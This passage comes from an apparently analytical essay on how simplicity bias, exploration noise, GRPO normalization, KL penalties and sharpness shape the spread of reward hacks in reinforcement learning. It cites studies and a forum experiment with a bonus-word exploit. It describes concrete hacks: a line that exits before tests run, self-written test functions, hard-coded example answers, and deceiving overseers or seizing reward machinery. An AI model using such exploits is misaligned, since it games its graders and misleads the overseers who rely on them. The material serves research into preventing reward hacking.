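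A simple curve with no adjustable parameters fitted the counts. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent and implies that probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because no sample could reach the rarest functions. The group explained the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability that a function can have. The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any strong bias must favour simple functions.

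The scarcity of simple functions counteracts a preference for them, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the two effects almost exactly cancel in ordinary networks, so random weights are about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity. Using units with an S-shaped response (tanh) and drawing larger weights weakened the bias. Each of the simplest functions was then still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually produced a complex one.

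The difference persisted after training. The group trained networks on half of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers, so the data alone can't determine the other 64. Networks with the stronger bias did much better when the target was simple, and the function they learned was typically simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly on the unseen half.

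These were supervised tasks, but if a similar bias holds for policies, a policy that has learned a trick in half of the situations would tend to extend it to the others, because "always do this" is the simplest rule that fits its experience. An exploit that differs arbitrarily from one situation to the next would not spread this way, so training would have to find it separately in each.

### The preference depends on the design

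Simplicity bias comes partly from engineers' design choices. In experiments with random weights, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. The ReLU result does not conflict with the earlier finding that ReLUs weaken spectral bias, because that finding concerns the order in which networks learn during training. Layer normalization and residual connections, both standard components, pushed networks towards simple functions or kept them there. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed them towards complex ones. Adding units to each layer made no difference.

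Transformers contain components of both kinds. The group found that untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generated fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing the standard units with sine or tanh units made the sequences less repetitive.

The group also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its untrained outputs looked like noise and it was practically useless as a learner, so developers can't discard the bias altogether. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best units for particular tasks. For image classification, they found units nearly identical to ReLUs and their close relatives. On several other tasks, they found units that favoured more complex functions and performed better. As with spectral bias, developers may weaken the preference for simple functions wherever that improves performance.

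### One line against a thousand algorithms

The main objection to the claim accepts that simplicity bias is real. It holds that the bias often favours the exploit.

An exploit can be a simpler function than the honest policy, if simplicity is measured by the number of bits needed to describe each one. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, and an automatic grader gives full reward whenever the tests report no failure. A line of code that ends the program before the tests run may earn that reward on every problem. If the line is thirty characters long, it takes at most 240 bits. Solving the problems honestly requires different algorithms for sorting, finding routes, parsing dates and so on. If it requires a thousand algorithms of a thousand bits each, the honest policy needs a million bits.

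Like the master code, this line takes up a small part of the action space but is the same in every state, so both biases favour it once the policy has found it during training.

The comparison depends on what the network already knows. A language model trained on millions of programs has already learned most of those thousand algorithms before reinforcement learning starts, so the additional description needed for honest work may be short. It has also learned how programs exit and how test files work. Pretraining therefore shortens both descriptions, and the raw bit counts overstate the exploit's advantage.

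### Shortcuts in supervised learning

In a close parallel from supervised learning, a classifier may learn to recognize water birds by the water behind them, then fail on a photo of a duck on land. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues with coining the term *shortcut learning* in 2020 for this reliance on surface regularities.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, designed datasets that a network could classify using either simple or complex features. Each example had 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. One number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class perfectly, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a classifier using that number alone needed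 four thresholds.

After training, the researchers shuffled parts of the data among examples to see which parts the networks used. Shuffling the simple number reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex numbers did not change the predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers, even in a network with 2,000 hidden units. Networks trained without the simple number learned the complex ones well.

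Another version of the test used images. Each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class made no difference, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

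In the experiment closest to the programming case, the simple feature predicted the class only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature, with seven bands, predicted it every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new examples, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. They scored above 98 percent on the training examples, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning a complex feature, which had none.

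These are extreme results on artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use such datasets because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Networks also may not always ignore the complex feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that respond to the photograph in the digit-and-photograph task.

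The strength of the shortcut matters as well. For a simple linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to win:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature in the input, and α is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. A spurious feature that agrees with the label 75 percent of the time must be more than twice as strong as the genuine feature. If it always agrees, it needs only to be stronger. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a similar dependence on strength for handwritten digits with one misleading pixel. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features at a more even pace, when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright.

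### When the longer rule wins

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the choice between features into a calculation. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message has to describe the rule, and then correct the rule's mistakes. For N training examples its expected length, apart from a term that is the same for every rule, is

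L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. A short, inaccurate rule has the lower total when N is small. A longer and more accurate one overtakes it at

N = (L_long − L_short) / (D_short − D_long).

A shortcut that predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 75 percent of the time leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If a perfect rule takes 8,100 more bits to describe than the shortcut, then after about 10,000 examples it takes fewer bits to describe the rule and the labels together using the perfect rule.

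The group tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour gave the right answer for three-quarters of the images. Networks trained on few images used colour, and those trained on more used shape.

In another version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85 percent of the time. Colour indicated opposite labels in two equally common groups of images, so it was useless alone. Each group had its own 50 random patterns, one of which appeared in the last column of pixels in each image. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the group and then use colour to predict the label without error. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns only with more data. Longer lists of patterns increased the amount of data needed for the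 switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That is good support for the formula, though the evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The group estimated L by measuring how quickly a network learned each feature in isolation, so the result shows that ease of learning predicts which feature wins. It doesn't show that the length of a rule written in English or code would predict this.

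The two versions support opposite sides of the debate. The colour shortcut, which the networks learned first, resembles an exploit that is easy to describe, while the patterns, which they learned last, resemble the table of separate codes. The networks did what their designers wanted between the two switching points. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data can protect against complicated, unreliable features.

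A reward exploit can remove this safe interval. The colour shortcut eventually lost because it was wrong on a quarter of the training images. A line of code that stops the tests has a shorter description than the honest rule and makes no mistakes by the grader's standard, so more data never favours the honest rule. Even an occasional failure may not help much. If the line failed on 1 percent of problems, each result would take about 0.08 extra bits to encode. An honest rule that was a million bits longer would then need about 12 million examples before it gave the shorter total description. This calculation treats rewarded answers as labels, so it leaves out the time a policy needs to find the exploit.

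### Exploits that need a plan for each situation

Defenders of the claim can answer that the strongest Goodhart arguments concern a system that pursues its proxy through a long series of actions suited to its circumstances, rather than one that stops the tests. Such a system might deceive one overseer about a particular project, or take control of the specific machines that record its reward. These plans differ with the people, software and safeguards involved. If a policy had to store each plan separately, the exploit would be like the random patterns but far longer, and simplicity bias would work against it.

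This answer is sound for stored plans but weaker for a policy that can construct plans, because "find the actions that raise the score, and take them" is a short rule that produces a different plan in each situation. Millidge's caveat about search arising inside a network applies here. Difficult honest work also requires planning, so a capable policy may already have learned to plan. Specifying the exploit would then require little more than a change of target.

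A long plan is also hard to complete by chance, however simple the rule behind it. If an exploit takes 20 steps and the policy gets each step right half the time by chance, it completes the exploit about once in a million attempts. A rule can be short to state and still take many steps to carry out, so simplicity and plan length need separate treatment.

The table below combines them. It assumes that the policy has no general planning ability and that the reward comes only when the exploit is complete. The order is clear for the top-left and bottom-right cells, but the other two can come in either order. For example, a shared exploit that succeeds once in a million attempts takes about a million attempts to find. Ten thousand separate exploits that each succeed once in ten attempts take only about 100,000 attempts in total, although the network must then memorize them all.

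| | Short to carry out | Long to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared across situations** | Learned first, and possibly before the honest skill. Example: one line that stops any test from running. | Found late, because chance rarely completes it, but quick to spread to other situations afterwards. Example: the same 20-step route to the grader's stored answers in every task. |
| **Specific to each situation** | Learned piece by piece, starting with the commonest situations. Example: a separate code for each task. | Learned last or never. Example: a different long plan to deceive each overseer. |

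## How does reinforcement learning treat a narrow, high peak in reward?

Unlike a supervised learner, a policy learns only from the rewards of the actions it tries, so even an enormous reward has no effect until the policy earns it. How the policy explores determines how long that takes, and the rule that turns rewards into weight changes determines what happens next.

### Random actions blur the reward

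Many robot-control policies output a continuous action, such as the torque on a joint, and add random noise to try nearby actions. Suppose the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ. Training then raises the average reward of the noisy actions, which is in effect a blurred copy of the reward and can differ greatly from the reward of the action at their centre. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) calls this average a smoothed action value and shows that its gradients are enough to train the policy.

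For a Gaussian-shaped peak, the blurring has an exact formula. If the peak has height H and width w, and actions have d dimensions, averaging over the noise gives another Gaussian-shaped peak with the same centre, width √(w² + σ²) and height

H (w / √(w² + σ²))^d.

If w is much larger than σ, the height hardly changes. If w is much smaller, every dimension multiplies the height by roughly w/σ.

In one dimension, noise of 0.1 blurs a spike of height 10 and width 0.01 down to a height of about 0.995. It also lowers a hill of height 1 and width 1 to about 0.995, so the spike loses its tenfold advantage. In two dimensions, the spike's height falls to about 0.1 and the hill's to about 0.99. In ten dimensions, a modest number for a robot, the spike's height falls to about a billionth and the hill's only to 0.95.

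Less noise restores the spike's value. In two dimensions, the spike overtakes the hill once σ falls below about 0.03, and at σ = 0.01 it is worth 5. But the blurred spike also becomes narrower, so a policy must be closer to the spike to move towards it. Suppose, in one dimension, that the spike is half a unit from the top of the hill. On the hill's side, the average reward slopes towards the spike within about 0.32 of it when σ = 0.1, but only within about 0.06 when σ = 0.01.

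A policy at the top of the hill with noise of 0.1 would land within 0.01 of the spike's centre about once in three million attempts. With noise of 0.01, it would practically never land there. If training also adjusts the noise level σ, it tends to reduce σ when the policy is at the top of any peak, because less noise there means a higher average reward. The policy may therefore settle on the hill before it samples the spike.

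*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses the equations for heat spreading through a material to analyse how noise blurs the reward landscape. Too much noise smooths away the best solution. Too little leaves the landscape jagged and hard to optimize, especially in systems with chaotic dynamics, so designers can't simply remove the noise.

The blurring affects peaks that are narrow over actions, and a lookup table with the same noise would miss the same spikes.

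### Noise in the weights

*Evolution strategies* make many copies of a network, add a little random noise to each copy's weights, run the copies, and move the network's weights towards those that earned more reward. This blurs the reward by averaging it over nearby weights, which penalizes peaks that are narrow in weight space. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that the highest blurred reward can't exceed the highest original reward, and that in general the same weights aren't guaranteed to be close to optimal for both.

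In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect on artificial landscapes with two variables. On one, the reward rose along a path that steadily narrowed. With a noise level of 0.12, evolution strategies stopped partway because too many of the altered copies fell off the path. Ordinary gradient ascent, which follows the slope at a single point, reached the end. Another landscape had a ring of reward around a central hole with zero reward. With high noise, evolution strategies settled in the hole because most of the copies landed on the ring.

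A third landscape had a series of small peaks on the slope up to its maximum. With high noise, the search passed over them and reached the maximum, while gradient ascent got stuck on the first small peak. Blurring can therefore keep a method from reaching a narrow optimum or help it past narrow obstacles to a better one.

The group then trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, using a network with about 167,000 weights. They compared evolution strategies with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks and mutates them, and with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that adds noise to actions. All three methods produced networks that scored about 6,000 points. The researchers then disturbed the weights of ten networks from each method, a thousand times per network, with noise of the same size as evolution strategies had used in training. The evolution-strategies networks kept a significantly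 larger share of their reward than the others.

This is good evidence that noise in the weights leads to flatter regions of weight space. It doesn't show that evolution strategies missed a better gait, since the researchers compared networks with similar scores. Only the artificial landscapes show the method missing an optimum. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) later disputed how different the method is from ordinary gradient estimation by proving that the two converge. Most language-model training adds no such noise to the weights, so whether its exploits lie in flat regions would have to be measured directly.

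### How long a rare behaviour takes to spread

For a language model, the important quantity is how often it produces the rewarded behaviour, because it chooses among discrete words and there is no continuous peak to blur. Let p be the probability of an exploit, and suppose the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The policy gives the exploit a score θ and produces it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is the softmax rule for two options.

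The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves θ at this rate, and each unit of θ changes p by a further p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p appears because the exploit earns reward only when it occurs, and the other because a given change in score has little effect on a small probability. While p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = p², so 1/p = 1/p₀ − t, where p₀ is the starting probability. The exploit becomes the dominant behavior after a time of about 1/p₀.

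Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), speeds this up. The growth law becomes

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2),

and the takeover time falls to about 2/√p₀. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this law for GRPO, a common method for training language models. They write it for the shrinking share of unrewarded answers, which gives the same equation because p and 1 − p play symmetric roles.

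The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. This cancels the slope p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate and dp/dt = p(1 − p). The odds of the exploit then grow exponentially, and its probability p reaches one half at time t ≈ ln(1/p₀).

| Update rule | Growth while rare | Takeover time | p₀ = 0.001 | p₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
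| Plain softmax gradient | p² | 1/p₀ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rewards divided by their standard deviation | p^(3/2) | 2/√p₀ | 63 | 2,000 |
| Natural gradient | p | ln(1/p₀) | 7 | 14 |

The time units depend on the step size, so these aren't numbers of training steps, and comparisons along each row are more reliable. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer multiplies its takeover time by a thousand under the plain gradient, by about 32 with normalized rewards, and by only 2 under the natural gradient.

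All three results assume that the exact average reward is available during training. When training uses samples instead, a behaviour with probability 0.001 takes a thousand attempts on average to appear once, whichever update rule is used. The natural gradient's advantage is especially easy to lose with samples, because its update must weight a rare success very heavily to make up for its rarity. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that a closely related rule has noisier sampled updates than the softmax gradient for this reason.

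Learning the best behaviour can take much longer when a rival behaviour also earns a decent reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the policy began with a 5 percent probability of taking the best action and 1 percent for a decent rival, the plain gradient brought it close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When the two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the rival and needed more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. Honest work can delay a policy's move to a higher-reward exploit in the same way.

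The plain gradient is also slow to bring back a behaviour that earlier training has made rare. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), a softmax policy played a guessing game against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy adapted late and lost more reward in longer games, while the losses of Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies probabilities directly, stayed nearly constant. For the same reason, a loophole that opens late in training could go unused for a long time if the policy has almost stopped producing the behaviour that the loophole rewards.

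### What GRPO does with a single success

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) became widely known through DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For each prompt, it samples a group of rollouts, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each rollout.

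Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, and that one rollout in a group of 16 finds an exploit while the others fail. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of

(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9,

and each failure has one of about −0.26. As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes it for a success rate p, a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as successes become rarer.

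The size of the whole update is a better guide, since a rare success is only one rollout among many. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with k successes among G rollouts, the update is

√(k(G − k))/G

multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the successful and failed rollouts. One success in 16 gives a factor of 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5 that an even split gives. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, squares this factor, so one success gives less than a quarter of its maximum.

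If all 16 rollouts fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the group provides no learning signal. At p = 0.001, this happens in 98.4 percent of groups. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect, and so would also have zero advantages.

Because of these empty groups, the table's figure of 63 units is too optimistic for real group sizes. As long as the exploit is much rarer than one in G, a group contains a single success with probability about Gp, and that success gives an update factor of √(G − 1)/G. The average factor is therefore about p√(G − 1), instead of the √p in the large-group theory. With 16 rollouts per group and p₀ = 0.001, the takeover time is about 260 units. That is still about four times faster than the plain gradient, but it again scales as 1/p₀ until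 the exploit is common enough to appear in most groups.

Bay and Yearick checked the effect in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable number. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. When an automatic grader rewards a rare exploit, it produces the same pattern of zeros and ones as a hard problem, so GRPO would give the exploit the same boost. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) had already derived the objective behind this boost. For large groups, it is the average of arcsin(√p) over prompts, up to a constant factor, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Near p = 0, this function rises much more steeply than p.

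When only one rollout in a group succeeds, the update can't separate the part that earned the reward from the rest, so training also reinforces the rollout's irrelevant phrases. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update improves with the number of successes in the group.

### When honest work already earns the reward

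GRPO reinforces a rare exploit much less when honest answers often pass. Suppose honest answers pass 80 percent of the time and the exploit always passes. The exploit's average reward is then only 0.2 higher, and the standard deviation is about 0.4 even while the exploit is rare. In the equation that Rad and colleagues give for imperfect graders, the exploit's probability p then grows at a rate of about 0.5p². Starting from 0.001, the exploit would take about 2,000 units of time to become common, even with large groups. In a group of 16 with 13 passes, every passing answer has an advantage of about 0.48, whether it is honest or an exploit.

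If honest answers also always pass, the exploit earns no extra reward. Rad and colleagues show that when several behaviours earn the same full reward, their idealized GRPO concentrates on the one that was most common at the start. Honest answers would then displace a rare exploit, and a common exploit would displace a rarer, stranger one that scores no better. This supports part of the reply to Goodhart arguments, but the protection comes from competition between behaviours and doesn't require a preference for smooth functions. It also disappears on prompts the policy can't solve honestly.

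Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found signs of this competition in *SimHack* (2026). They recorded 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models learned to write programs scored by graders with a known loophole. In one set-up, the prompt mentioned a test function but didn't show it, so the model could write its own version and pass. Cheating and honest success earned the same reward. Cheating came to dominate earlier in runs that moved from easy problems to hard ones than in many alternatives. The researchers suggest that late in these runs, honest successes were too rare to compete with cheating.

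Once an exploit is common, GRPO can quickly make it dominant. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56 percent of the model's answers that passed the grader were already hacks after supervised training. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 answers in each, hacks made up 98 percent of the passing answers, and only 2 percent of all answers were correct. The experiment did not test how long a rare exploit would take to become common.

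### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Developers often penalize a language model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference's. In the two-option example, the plain gradient with this penalty moves the exploit's score at the rate

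p(1 − p)[1 − β(θ − θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the starting score. At the start θ equals θ₀, so the penalty does nothing to slow the exploit's first rise. Its effect grows with the logarithm of the increase in odds, and growth stops once the odds have been multiplied by e^(1/β). For an exploit that starts at 0.001, β = 0.1 allows it to reach about 96 percent, while β = 0.2 holds it at about 13 percent.

GRPO weakens this protection because it divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves the penalty as it is. Mroueh describes GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which fully optimizes the policy against advantages computed from the previous one. If p is the exploit's share before a round, its odds afterwards are

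reference odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation never exceeds one half, so the multiplier is at least about e^(2/β). With β = 0.2, the exploit that the plain gradient would hold at 13 percent takes over completely.

A much stronger penalty makes the formula unstable. With β = 5 and a starting share of 0.001, the exploit's share rises to about 35 percent in the first round, falls to about 0.15 percent in the second, and keeps swinging. Ordinary training takes smaller steps, which should dampen these swings, though Mroueh saw some oscillation when training a small Qwen model on school mathematics with β = 0.1. Average success in that training rose from 21 to 37.5 percent, but it hardly changed on sampled problems that the reference model never solved. The formula predicts this, because multiplying odds of zero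 leaves them at zero. The formula omits *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability. Rad and colleagues find that clipping doesn't change the average growth law when steps are small.

A penalty on distance from the *current* policy limits the size of each step but not the total drift. Rad and colleagues show that for small steps this penalty produces the natural-gradient law, under which rare behaviours spread fastest. We therefore can't tell from the phrase "KL penalty" whether a training method restrains a rare exploit or speeds it up.

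An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many behaviours. With two options and a coefficient τ, the bonus changes the bracketed term in the score's rate of change to 1 − τθ. At p = 0.001, θ is about −6.9, so a bonus with τ = 0.1 raises the exploit's effective advantage from 1 to about 1.7. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an entropy bonus can also make natural-gradient methods converge linearly, so the error shrinks by a constant fraction at each step. But the bonus favours every behaviour that is rarer than usual, including useless ones. When a policy has millions of possible answers, very little of the extra exploration will go to any particular exploit.

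### How shared weights spread an exploit

The takeover times so far are for a policy that learns each situation separately, as a lookup table would. In a network, reinforcing a success on one prompt also changes behaviour on others, just as correcting one error in supervised learning changes the outputs for similar inputs.

An exploit that works on every prompt is easier to find, because a success on any prompt will do. If each rollout has a 0.001 probability of finding it, about 64 percent of batches with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt contain at least one success, compared with 1.6 percent of 16-rollout groups for a single prompt. Reinforcing that success also makes the exploit more likely on the other prompts, so later batches contain more successes. The master code, which works on every task, would spread this way after a single lucky guess.

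Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes such effects. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of honest success, cheating and other failures, and it learns from recorded runs how an outcome on one prompt shifts the probabilities on the rest. They fitted it to runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when cheating would reach half of the rollouts in runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. This result tests the simulator as a whole, so it doesn't show how much modeling the spread between prompts contributed.

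In the second set-up, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could pass by satisfying only those. At first, most programs that passed this way were ordinary wrong attempts, and few just listed the expected answers. But listing the answers came to dominate. This is probably because ordinary wrong attempts fail in different ways, while "return the answers in the examples" is one rule that a network can apply to every prompt.

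The group also found that a higher initial rate of cheating didn't always lead to an earlier takeover, contrary to what the single-prompt formulas suggest. The timing also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and chance. More rollouts per prompt could make the takeover happen earlier, as one would expect if the policy first has to find the exploit by chance.

Exploits that differ between situations don't get this help, and learning one can make another harder to find. Suppose task 1041 needs a code that starts with 7 and task 1042 needs one that starts with 0. Unless the network can already tell the two tasks apart, a success on the first makes it more likely to start with 7 on both, so it tries the right code for the second even less often.

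Reinforcement learning makes this conflict worse because the policy generates its own data. Whichever behaviour improves first then appears more often in that data, earns more reward and has more influence on the shared weights. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can force an agent to learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things in parallel would be faster.

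Language models show similar interference between legitimate skills. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, across four benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it could solve in 256 attempts. As the model improved on some problems, it became less likely to produce correct solutions to others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem after another and found that returning to an earlier problem could suppress abilities gained since. If exploits interfere in the same way, a policy would struggle to accumulate ten thousand separate codes, because learning each new one could make it lose some of the codes it already had.

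## Are reward hacks found at sharp optima?

How training handles narrow peaks matters only if exploits sit on them. A few experiments offer evidence on this by measuring how the reward changes when researchers perturb a policy's weights or outputs. They test sharpness over parameters and narrowness over actions, but not sharpness over states, the property that spectral bias works against.

### The bonus word

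The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* starts from the intuition that good text depends on a complicated relationship among many word choices, so using a few particular words more often shouldn't improve it much. If a small change to the policy raises the reward dramatically, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward.

The post applies this intuition to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score highly on a second network that predicts human ratings. At each position in the text, the modified method compares the language model's top-ranked next token (a word or part of a word) with a randomly sampled one. Training reinforces the top-ranked token if it is only slightly better, and makes it less likely if it is much better.

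Let q be the favourite's probability and g its extra advantage over a sampled token, in standard deviations. The update adds a times the ordinary gradient and b times the favourite's gradient, where

a = (1 − q)(1 + g) + q(1 − g)^10,

b = −(1 − q)g − q(1 − (1 − g)^10).

For a favourite with probability 0.9 and a gain of 0.05, a is about 0.64 and b is about −0.37, so the ordinary update is stronger. If the gain is 0.5, a falls to about 0.15 and b to about −0.95, so the penalty is stronger.

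The test used GPT-2 small and a reward based on a sentiment classifier, which usually ranged from −0.5 for very negative text to 0.5 for very positive text. As a deliberate flaw, any output containing "Nietzsche" scored 1.0. Fifty agents were trained with ordinary RLHF and 50 with the modified method, always from the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". After training, 85 percent of outputs contained "Nietzsche" under ordinary RLHF, compared with 26 percent under the modified method.

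The modified method seems to have delayed the exploit more than prevented it. Its agents scored below 0.5 for most of training, but near the end their scores rose into the range that requires the bonus word. The exploit did no measurable harm in this test. When the author scored the final agents on sentiment alone, the two groups differed by 0.002, well within the 0.025 margin of error. A human judge would probably have disliked the repetition, but the classifier did not penalize it.

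The author then looked for sharpness in the weights, using the top eigenvector of the *Hessian*, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. This eigenvector is the direction in which the slope changes fastest. The author moved each network's weights along it and plotted how the training objective changed, for ten ordinary RLHF agents on a reward with a bonus and on one without. In this version, each use of the bonus word added another 1.0, with no upper limit, and the agents learned to repeat it constantly.

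Close to the trained weights, the curvature was similar for agents that had learned the exploit and agents that had no exploit to learn. Only larger changes to the weights showed a difference, with the exploiting agents on larger peaks in the objective than the others. The difference was much clearer when the author changed only the last layer, which determines the probabilities of the next token. The exploiting agents' objective then fell steeply on one side, while the other agents' peaks were nearly flat.

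These plots suggest that the exploit was sharp over parameters, but they compare agents trained on different rewards. The post warns that objective values aren't directly comparable between runs, which makes it hard to tell a sharper peak from a differently scaled one. A legitimate skill that earned an unlimited bonus might have produced a similar peak.

The exploit was also a constant function of the state, since there was only one prompt and one word to write. A preference for smooth functions therefore did not make the network less likely to learn it.

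### Can a cheat be robust?

One commenter on the post worried that the experiment was tailored to the algorithm. The reward had one bonus word, and the algorithm penalizes one favoured token at a time. If two different words earned the bonus, the algorithm might suppress one while the policy used the other. The commenter wanted a test with two reward models, one for training and one to stand in for the true reward.

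Another commenter compared reward hacking to cheating on a mathematics exam. An honest student might score 80 percent when alert and 60 percent when tired. A cheat might score 100 percent when alert but get caught and score zero when tired. Cheating is then the sharp policy, because it fails badly when the student performs slightly worse. But a student far more capable than the teacher could cheat successfully even when tired. The cheat would recover from the mistakes in nearby policies, so the peak would no longer be sharp.

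The post's author replied that intelligence doesn't change where the reward and the true goal diverge. The commenter responded with the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier, where success earns 100 points, failure loses 1,000, and ejecting safely earns nothing. Landing is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than about 91 percent of the time. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react can't correct a late mistake and should eject. A pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second can, so small errors no longer ruin the landing. Faster reactions change how the reward varies with the policy, even though the payoffs stay the same, because the ability to correct mistakes is part of the policy.

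The author also pointed out that a cheat can be simple to describe and still be fragile. Suppose seizing control of the reward takes five correct actions in a row. A policy that gets four of them right may earn almost nothing. This is a fair point about policies that can't recover from errors. If each action fails 10 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 59 percent of the time, but allowing one retry per action raises this to 95 percent. A third commenter predicted that penalizing fragility would produce either a very robust but unintelligent policy or, if the reward still favoured it, a policy that takes over the reward and corrects its own errors.

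So even if today's exploits are sharp, those of more capable policies may be flatter. Legitimate solutions can also be fragile, as the carrier landing shows, so penalizing sharpness may discourage them too.

### From flat weights to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the intuition into a mathematical argument. They claim that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy, and that keeping training in flatter regions therefore keeps the proxy more accurate. Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

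J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the same distance from the top, a sharper peak has a steeper slope, so the penalty pushes training away from it.

The first step of the argument is that flatness in the weights implies flatness over actions. A maximum is flat if changing the weights by E or less never lowers the average proxy reward by more than a small amount ℓ. The policy chooses a mean action and adds Gaussian noise Z of fixed size. Changing the weights moves the mean action by a distance D, which depends on E and on how strongly the action responds to the weights. If changing the weights barely lowers the proxy reward, then moving the action by D must barely lower it too.

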